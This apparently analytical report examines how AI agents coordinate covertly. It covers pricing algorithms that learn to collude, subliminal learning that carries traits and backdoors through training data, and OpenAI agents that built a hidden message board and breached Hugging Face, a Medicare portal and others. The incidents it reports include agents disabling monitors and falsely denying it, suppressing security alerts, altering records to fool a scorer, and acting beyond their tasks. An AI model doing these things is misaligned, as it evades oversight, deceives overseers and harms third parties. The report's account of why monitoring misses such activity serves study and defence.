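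There is less evidence from live markets. Calvano and colleagues cite a finding that over a third of the sellers of about 1,600 popular Amazon items had automated their pricing by 2015. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Mark-ups would be expected to grow faster if the programs had learned to coordinate, but better forecasts of what each customer will pay could have the same effect. Firms rarely disclose how their programs work, and researchers can seldom tell from prices alone why they are high.

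### Whether to call it collusion

In everyday use, collusion means a secret agreement, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. None of these programs colluded in that sense, because they had no way to agree to anything.

Many economists define collusion by the strategy firms use. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices up, and their programs meet that test. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Under that definition, a program that is merely bad at competing would count as colluding. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory held back output even more than programs with memory. They couldn't have been punishing each other, so they had probably failed to learn.

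The narrower definition is more useful for judging how serious a case is. An owner who loses money because a program prices badly will probably replace it, but an owner whose program profits because it and its rival avoid undercutting each other has no reason to look more closely. Calvano's programs are clearly the second kind. The language models are harder to place, because their responses look like reward and punishment, but they sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which costs both firms money. Some of their behavior may have been simple caution about lowering prices.

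"Coordination" is a safer word for all these cases because it doesn't imply an agreement. The firms know that their programs watch competitors' prices, so the path between the programs isn't secret. But they may not know that one program now uses its prices to punish and reward a rival's program. Ignorance of this may be a weak defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

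### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Competing firms' agents might also affect each other through training. If a developer trained its next model on firms' inputs to the current one, information about one firm's pricing could reach a rival's agent. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by keeping their queries out of the models' training, but they leave open whether it is a realistic worry. Research on another subject has since made it more plausible that training data can carry information a reader would not find in it.

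In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

1. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They removed every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers.
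3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. As the headline suggests, harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

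In these experiments, the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same trained model, called the base model, or from base models that behaved very similarly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal values called activations. Telling the model that it loves owls shifts these activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks when it continues a list of numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those picks ends up with much the same shift, and because it has the same base model, the shift makes it favour owls too. A student with a different base model represents owls differently, so learning from the numbers doesn't have this effect.

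Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the shift. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher was writing its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the corresponding shift from a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

However, a single shift may not explain everything that can pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also inherit skills and backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger). In one test, subliminal training took a model's accuracy at counting letters to 59.8%, while the best single shift the researchers could find raised it from 27.3% to only 48.8%. In another, students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of attempts. Transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026)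 used 30 favourite colours as traits and found that students often came to prefer a colour related to the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer is not confined to text.

Sceptics doubt that the effect is robust enough to matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a training method that reduces the computing resources needed by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one set-up, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, against a baseline of 8.9%. Blank and colleagues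 also found the effect only with LoRA, though they regard this dependence as part of how the effect works. It isn't certain that the effect always depends on LoRA, because Cloud's team found it in OpenAI models trained through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI does not publish the training method it uses there.

Changing the prompt may hide the trait without removing it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to love owls, then built a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. Across three chains, the share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning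 owls, as Nief and colleagues would predict. But their activations were still shifted in the owl direction, and adding a tenth student's shift to the base model's activations made it mention owls even without a system prompt.

Those percentages come from favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers for producing many usable lists. A fourth chain ended when its teacher answered mostly in words and the filter left too little to train on. Vo and colleagues also cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models of different designs. If that holds up, using a different base model would offer less protection than the first experiments suggested.

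These findings all come from laboratory experiments in which researchers planted the traits on purpose, but the same conditions are common outside the laboratory. Many companies adapt the same freely available base models, often with LoRA. They also train on text that other models wrote, sometimes without knowing it, because so much of the web now contains such text. Companies usually mix in a lot of other data, which might dilute the effect. Subliminal learning also differs from what OpenAI thinks happened with its message boards, where training had directly rewarded agents for contacting one another.

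The wholesaler could face this problem when it replaces its invoice agent. Suppose the old agent had become lenient towards one supplier, and the wholesaler trains a new agent, built on the same base model, on the old agent's drafts. Even if the wholesaler first deletes every draft about that supplier, the new agent might still inherit some of the leniency from drafts about other suppliers' chairs and tables. This could happen even if the wholesaler had switched off the old agent months earlier.

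## Why one organisation's monitoring misses a hidden connection

An operator can run standard monitoring exactly as planned and still overlook a hidden connection. To find one from its own records, it needs five conditions to hold:

1. Its systems record the activity.
2. The record is complete and true.
3. The activity looks unusual in the unit that the monitor inspects, such as a single run or login.
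4. The alert does not get lost among false ones.
5. The alert reaches someone who grasps what it means and can act on it.

The connection stays hidden if any one of these conditions fails. If each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, all five hold only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfect logging would raise that only to 66%. Because the rates multiply, an operator that improves one step may find few more connections than before, though nobody has measured these rates for AI agents.

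### Activity that nobody records or reads

An operator has to decide what to log before it knows which connections will matter. It usually starts from the ones it knows about, so its logs are likely to miss the others. The wholesaler logs payments and network addresses, but not which run opens which file in the shared folder, because the manager doesn't think of the folder as a path between runs. When one run saves a corrected currency table and sixty others use it, the log shows only that a file was saved.

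OpenAI had more evidence available, because the agents' messages stayed on the package server and their chains of thought described what they were doing. But OpenAI reports that its monitoring of chains of thought had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research work such as training and testing. Nobody routinely read the records that would have revealed the message board most plainly. OpenAI has since said that it monitors the complete records, including chains of thought, of GPT-6 Astra and similar models inside the company.

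Agents can also create gaps in monitoring. On 3 October 2026, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from a program and then denied doing so, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

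OpenAI did not class the two October incidents among its most severe, and Engadget notes that neither led to a break-in at another organisation. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. They may have been following instructions clumsily, or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring and find reasons for doing so. OpenAI is testing for such a tendency and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

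The agent's motive matters less for detection than its false denial. An operator normally takes the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the monitor is no longer there, no alerts will appear even when something is wrong, and a user who believes the agent's denial has no reason to check.

### Records that are incomplete or false

Investigators usually treat a run's record as reliable and check everything else against it. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents altered parts of about 7% of the records the team examined, and every alteration the team noticed was a small, obvious test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

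These two statements are hard to reconcile, because Wijk and colleagues believed that they had the authentic records, the kind an automatic scorer would have read. OpenAI's monitors may draw on a separate log. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system wrote it, while the investigators were counting entries that were false from the start. Neither report compares its finding with the other's, so the difference remains unexplained.

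The 7% is probably too low even for small alterations. It comes from a software search that found 96 altered records but missed at least one the investigators already knew about. They could not rule out subtler changes, since skilful alterations are hard to find. However, they saw no half-successful attempts at large, well-hidden changes, and they would expect to see some if agents had managed such changes. The agents also discussed the alterations openly in their chains of thought, and in every case the investigators saw, the target was the automatic scorer, not a human reader. Someone who compared an agent's reasoning with its recorded actions would have had a good chance of noticing the mismatch.

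Most of the records lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because some sandboxes had restarted. Together, they covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. They also gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Investigators rely heavily on timing to match one run's message to another run's reply. Without it, even a good record of each run may be of little help in working out how the runs affected one another.

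A record is also weaker evidence of what agents did if they could reach the system that keeps it. The secrets that agents read inside OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios does not report that the agents used these credentials.

### Activity that looks ordinary one run at a time

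Even a complete and accurate record helps only if something in it looks unusual. When agents used OpenAI's first message board, each login had a valid credential and a permitted destination, so a monitor that checked logins one at a time would have found nothing unusual.

Because the runs shared that credential, the server also logged many agents as one account. If four hundred of the wholesaler's runs use one login and each saves two files when it needs only one, the log shows one account saving eight hundred files. Nobody can tell from that total whether one run is misbehaving or all of them are passing messages to each other.

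*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two long-standing strategies for automatic detection. Signature detection compares activity with patterns defined in advance as undesirable. It works quickly on known attacks, but nobody writes a pattern for a way of communicating that nobody has thought of. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a particular user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch new behaviour, but if bad behaviour is already going on, it may learn to treat that as normal. OpenAI's agents left the first known file of this kind in April. A detector trained in June to recognise normal use would have learned from a server on which agents were already exchanging messages.

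Cybersecurity tests make the difficulty worse because the agent's job is to attack something. An alert about attack-like behaviour is strong evidence of misbehaviour in an accounts department, but in a hacking test well-behaved agents set off such alerts too. The alert therefore does little to show whether an agent has gone outside its task.

The same activity can look very different in a single run's record than in the server's cache. Wijk and colleagues examined a copy of the part of the cache that held the main board. It contained about 20 million files and folders, including some 1.2 million messages or pieces of files that agents had posted. They estimate from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest looked like the result of legitimate use. Someone who opened one run's record might have seen an agent installing software and creating a few folders, while someone who looked at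 that part of the cache as a whole would have found almost nothing normal. However, OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after the agents had been busy for twelve days, and the contents would have been less striking on the first evening.

### True alerts among thousands of false ones

Suppose an operator launches 1,000,000 runs, and 100 of them take part in a hidden connection. Its monitor flags 95% of the affected runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of the 10,094 alerts are true.

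If a clerk needs ten minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours, most of a working year. She spends more than 99% of that time on runs with nothing wrong.

People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare its target is. This is the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson showed what it means for computer security. He begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with false positives far outnumber sick people who test positive.

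He then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If the detector flagged all 20 and also wrongly flagged about one in every 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, only about 2% would be true.

Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few cases. In the example with a million runs, the possible improvements compare as follows.

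| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor in intrusion detection is the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions (quoted in Beznosov's 2012 lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*).

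The absence of an alert adds little information because affected runs are so rare. Of all runs, 99.99% are clean. Of the 989,906 runs that raise no alert, all but five are clean. An operator who sees no alert can therefore be only slightly more confident that a run is clean than an operator with no monitor at all.

Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms. He expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. His arithmetic is secure, but this prediction rests on an analogy, because he found no experiments on it in computer security and relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

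He assumed that a single security officer with other duties would handle the alerts, but an operator can now have a language model read every one. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 10,094 alerts to about 190, of which 90 would be true. But two checks that use the same record are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misled the first may also mislead the second.

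AI reviewers also make errors. One of Wijk and colleagues' AI reviewers initially missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, the reviewer did not make clear that an agent's change to a private code repository was malicious and deceptive.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as real detections. This would also help here because some alerts that staff dismiss as false may be real ones they misread.

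The base-rate problem probably explains less about OpenAI's case than about monitoring in general. A hidden connection may be rare across all of a company's runs but common in one group of them. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched on its July cybersecurity test joined the main board. If the total was 30,000, that is 4%, and the monitor in the example would have produced about 1,140 true alerts and 288 false ones. Staff also investigated the alerts that OpenAI describes from June and early July. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts those people were handling, so we can't tell whether earlier false alarms influenced their judgement.

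### Weak evidence from many runs

Staff can wait before acting on an alert about a user, because later alerts about the same user can strengthen or weaken their suspicion. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies as an answer to the base-rate problem.

Evidence from different runs can accumulate in a similar way. The calculation is easiest in odds:

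odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a hidden connection, divided by its probability if there is none. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 runs are affected, so the odds for any one run start at 1 to 9,999. The probability of an alert is 95% for an affected run and 1% for an unaffected one, so the likelihood ratio is 95. Multiplying the starting odds by 95 gives 95 to 9,999, which is a probability of 0.9%, as before.

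Now suppose the 100 affected runs form two groups of 50, and the operator's million runs consist of 20,000 such groups. The odds that any given group is connected are again 1 to 9,999. This time no run does anything striking. Each run's record is only 1.2 times as likely if its group is connected as if it is not, perhaps because the agent spent slightly longer than usual in the shared folder. One such record raises the probability of a connection from 0.010% to 0.012%, which is too low to justify an alert.

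If the 50 records are independent pieces of evidence, their ratios multiply to 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. This raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 48% (odds of about 9,100 to 9,999), even though no single run looks suspicious.

| Runs combined | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.012% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.06% |
| 25 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 48% |
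| 75 | 870,000 | 99% |

This result depends on the ratio of 1.2 accounting for everything in a run's record, including the absence of expected signs. Suppose the only clue is a long stay in the folder, which occurs in 36% of connected runs and 30% of others. A run with a long stay favours a connection by 1.2 to 1, but a run without one counts slightly against it, by 0.64 to 0.70. In a typical connected group of 50, 18 runs would show the sign and 32 would not, giving a combined ratio of only about 1.5. The operator would need roughly 1,100 connected runs to reach a combined ratio of 9,100.

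The assumption that the records are independent is also hard to meet. All the runs may use the same model with the same instructions, so a confusing sentence in those instructions could make every agent linger in the folder. Fifty records with the same innocent cause provide little more evidence than one. At OpenAI, impossible tasks would have been such a shared cause, because they led agents to probe the server whether or not they had heard from anyone else.

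Above all, the operator has to know which runs belong together. If only 25 of the 50 runs it combines are connected and the other 25 add no evidence either way, the probability falls from 48% to under 1%. The operator cannot try every combination, because a million runs contain an enormous number of possible groups of 50. The 50 oddest runs will also look suspicious together even if each is odd by chance. The operator therefore needs to group runs by something other than their oddness, such as a shared account or supplier, or a file they all opened.

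A user account would often provide that reason, but OpenAI's shared credential covered both connected and unconnected runs. Use of the package server didn't distinguish them either, since ordinary runs also used it. After the attack, the investigators knew exactly where on the server the main board was, so OpenAI could find nearly all the agents involved with a simple text search for that location. The search depended on knowing what the runs had in common, which was missing from the operator's view of the system.

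### Alerts that people read and misjudged

OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with cases of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's report does not describe what the team did with this knowledge.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, and recognised that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then agents had administrator rights over the server, and they kept using it for another week.

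Four of the five conditions had held that day. A system had recorded the activity, the record was accurate enough to trace, the scan had stood out, and the alert had reached people who investigated it. They identified the path correctly, but apparently didn't understand what the agents might do with it. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the advice, but a plausible one is that a model taking a hacking test would be expected to scan the network. Someone asking whether an intruder had got in would have been reassured to learn that the company's own test was responsible.

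Another alert followed on 5 July, after the server had gone down. This time the responders found clear signs of a break-in, including an account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and they rebuilt the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not yet aware of the message board or the significance of the messages. Agents were communicating again by 8 July.

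The July responders removed the unauthorised access and closed the flaw behind it, as a good investigation of a break-in would. But agents had built the first board with authorised access, so a search for unauthorised access was unlikely to find it. The responders were in much the same position as the wholesaler's manager, who stopped all her runs but left the faulty currency table in the folder.

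An internal team at OpenAI saw the board in use in late May, and on-call staff identified it in June, but the leaders who would have had to weigh this information in July had not received it. Each group also had only part of the evidence, and OpenAI had the same problem pooling evidence from its employees as it had pooling evidence from its runs. An agent leaving messages could be a curiosity, a scan could be part of a test, and an outage could be a technical fault followed by an ordinary security repair. Together, these events would have been much harder to explain away.

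Axios reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June sign is better described as one it failed to act on, because staff noticed it and interpreted much of it correctly. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but says this is clear with hindsight. It has not said how many similar alerts from hacking tests had turned out to be harmless, so it is harder to judge whether the June advice was unreasonable at the time.

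OpenAI says the wider problem arises because such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Recognising the board as dangerous took some of the security staff's skill at spotting intruders and some of the alignment researchers' skill at spotting a model that is pursuing the wrong goal. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in such a response and who can decide to pause a test.

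### Would an automatic reviewer have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products, which it had not used in these tests, would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. One of these safeguards is an automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding product. When an agent requests an action that requires elevated permissions, a second model examines the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

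This is relevant evidence, and it may understate what such a reviewer could do. Agents took many dangerous steps over several days, so a single flag might have been enough if someone had then stopped the test. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of catching each dangerous action would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. In practice its misses would probably not be independent, but a reviewer that misses many dangerous actions can still be useful against a long attack.

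However, OpenAI ran the experiment after the event, on runs it already knew were part of the incident. The test therefore measures how often the reviewer flags dangerous actions but not how often it flags harmless ones, and OpenAI gives no figure for the latter. Most runs are normally harmless, so if the reviewer often flagged those too, people might not have taken its flags seriously. For instance, OpenAI says its filters for customers' requests would have flagged the high-risk work in ExploitGym as unsafe. That work includes the hacking OpenAI had asked for, so such a flag doesn't distinguish an agent doing its task from one attacking Hugging Face.

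OpenAI also produced this result itself, and did not report how many runs it tested or what share of actions it meant by "most". Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they say that a different one, the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack. This is some evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it does not support any particular estimate of how effective the reviewer would have been.

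The agents also had no reason to adapt to a reviewer in July, because none was watching them. Agents that knew about a reviewer might have tried to fool it, as they tried to fool the scorer, or they might have given up once it began to block them. A replay of old records can't show which would have happened, because the agents in the records can't respond to a reviewer.

The reviewer may also miss the messages that form a hidden connection. In the product, it checks actions that need elevated permissions, but agents could post on the July board without them. If OpenAI had used the reviewer the same way during the tests, many of the messages might never have reached it. The finding concerns dangerous actions, and asking for ideas about a difficult bug is not obviously dangerous. The reviewer might therefore have caught the attack without revealing how the agents had organised it.

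OpenAI's second claim is more directly relevant to the board. It says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July agents were unusually easy to monitor this way because they often stated plainly that they were cheating or acting outside their task. The same monitoring may work less well on newer models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model can be monitored through its chains of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

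For an earlier alert to help, people would also have had to respond differently than they did to the alert on 27 June. That alert arrived two weeks before the breach. Its recipients worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but still advised letting the test continue.

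## Why evidence split between organisations delays discovery

When an AI agent harms another organisation, the agent's operator usually holds the records of what it did, while the harmed organisation sees the damage. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI struggled to combine what its own employees knew. This is harder for separate organisations, because neither may realise that the other has relevant evidence.

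### Matching two incomplete records

Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents, while looking for the price of timber, gets into a supplier's ordering system through a public translation website and changes some orders. The supplier finds the changes and traces the connection to the translation site, which thousands of people use. The wholesaler's log shows only that a run visited a translation site. The supplier therefore can't tell who changed its orders, and the wholesaler, which could find out, has no reason to look.

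To attribute the damage, someone needs to find an item that appears in both companies' records. The less likely it would be to appear in both if the incidents were unrelated, the stronger it is as evidence. A shared date is weak evidence because unrelated incidents often happen on the same day. An order number that the supplier never published is much stronger. A long password is almost impossible to guess, but if it has leaked onto the internet, two unrelated intruders may both have copied it.

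### From the attack to the match

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through the customer's application on Modal, which they had taken over, so Hugging Face could not simply trace the connections back to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' network access on 13 July. The last action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' own records also show them losing access that day.

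Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish, apparently using a framework built for security research. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that an AI company was testing its own unreleased model.

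The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI does not report checking at that point whether its own agents were responsible. In hindsight it had some reason to check, because it had recently rebuilt a server that agents in a hacking test had taken over. But Hugging Face's description would have fitted many attackers.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity around its package server, and by 17:37 staff had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs. The alert came from the break-in to OpenAI's own cloud, and there was no sign yet that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack on Hugging Face only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Otherwise, the discovery might have taken much longer.

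On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a user's account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face told them that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Willison points out that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility through this routine request. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

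Each of the three shared items would have been weaker without the others.

| Item that both companies had found | What it suggests | Why it is weaker alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Both companies were looking at the same theft | Agents had found some credentials in a public dataset, where others could have copied them |
| The name of OpenAI's package server | The intruders had some connection with OpenAI's internal network | An intruder can copy a name or plant it to mislead |
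| An account at a storage company | The same group was storing material from both places | The account's login had also leaked publicly |

A stranger might have picked up one of the leaked logins, but it is much less likely that a stranger would have had the credentials and the storage account and also left traces of an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI could then check the match against its agents' records, which showed each step of the attack.

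The match came roughly a day after OpenAI's alert. It was quick because Hugging Face had already investigated and could recognise what OpenAI had found. For most of the week between 13 and 20 July, neither company had a reason to compare evidence with the other.

### What Hugging Face could see from its side

Hugging Face's monitoring collects signals from across its systems and uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the break-in. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, explains on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe was too minor for staff to escalate. Hugging Face therefore had the same problem as an operator that looks at one run at a time, because each piece of evidence was weak on its own.

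Hugging Face also combined the signals late. According to noze, several layers of its security raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority for anyone to connect them in time. The agents did most of their work on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

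While shutting the agents out, the company recovered some of their logs from the relay. To work out what the agents had done, it matched the commands in those logs with records from its own platform, as it explains in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company identified about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that staff found after reproducing the key.

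There were too many actions to review by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face used language models. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller company without the necessary hardware would probably have needed longer.

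Some of the evidence was also misleading. Lee writes that the agents had scattered long monologues and test code through the systems, and that staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

Even this detailed record of actions did not reveal the reasons behind them. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and it had no chains of thought that could have pointed to the agents' interest in the scorer. It also referred to the attacker as "the agent" in its timeline, while OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents had taken part. The victim had good evidence of what happened to its systems, but the operator could see the number of agents and their aims much more clearly.

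### Two slower cases

Anyone could see the posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German-language wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The first visit was on 21 June, a day before the agents' posts nearly stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. Outside researchers published the case on 4 September. The reports on the Hugging Face attack of 26 August had not explicitly mentioned the wiki.

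The posts, their dates and the visits are documented. The researchers infer that OpenAI had discovered the message board and then stopped the agents. The timing supports this inference, but an address doesn't identify the visitor or show what that person understood, and the posts could have stopped because the exercise had ended. The 33 addresses are better evidence that people at OpenAI were interested, though those visits came too late to explain why the posts stopped. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, but this doesn't establish when it found out.

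The timeline of the Medicare case is firmer because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about it in November. An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

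Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They noticed it almost 36 hours later and began to check the claim on 14 September. Although OpenAI had contacted the right organisation, the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials, who could coordinate a response, did not hear about the email until nine days after it arrived.

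OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted more facts before contacting those affected. He agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing, so it had no investigation of its own to compare with OpenAI's evidence.

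| Case | Agents gain access | OpenAI learns of its agents' role | Others learn of it | Days until OpenAI knew | Further days until others knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 |
| Wiki | 24 May | 21 June (inferred) | 4 September, from outside researchers | 28 | 75 |
| Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 | At least 29 |

In the Medicare case, the delay after 12 August is harder to defend than the one before it, because by then OpenAI knew of the breach and whose portal it was. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication, and companies often hold back details of a security flaw until it is fixed. Waiting for a fix is a reason to tell the owner of the system at once, since the owner has to fix the flaw. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with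 partial information. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

An affected organisation may also misjudge what it sees. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agents' contact with the sites of three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The information may all have been public, but Majid and colleagues later found that the agents had also reached the institute's staging system, and so had used a route meant for staff.

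By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. It isn't clear how many of those organisations had already noticed something wrong.

### What outside investigators could establish

Outsiders can combine the two sides' evidence only if they can get access to it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, they had about 285 records of individual runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection is useful for studying the attackers but provides little evidence about agents that used the message board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 records, which it chose by whether the agent had used the main board. Some of these overlapped with the first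 set.

The additional records helped the team correct some of its mistakes. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a large project, but it was actually part of an agent's name. They eventually had strong evidence of how the agents communicated, which models were involved and how the attack developed.

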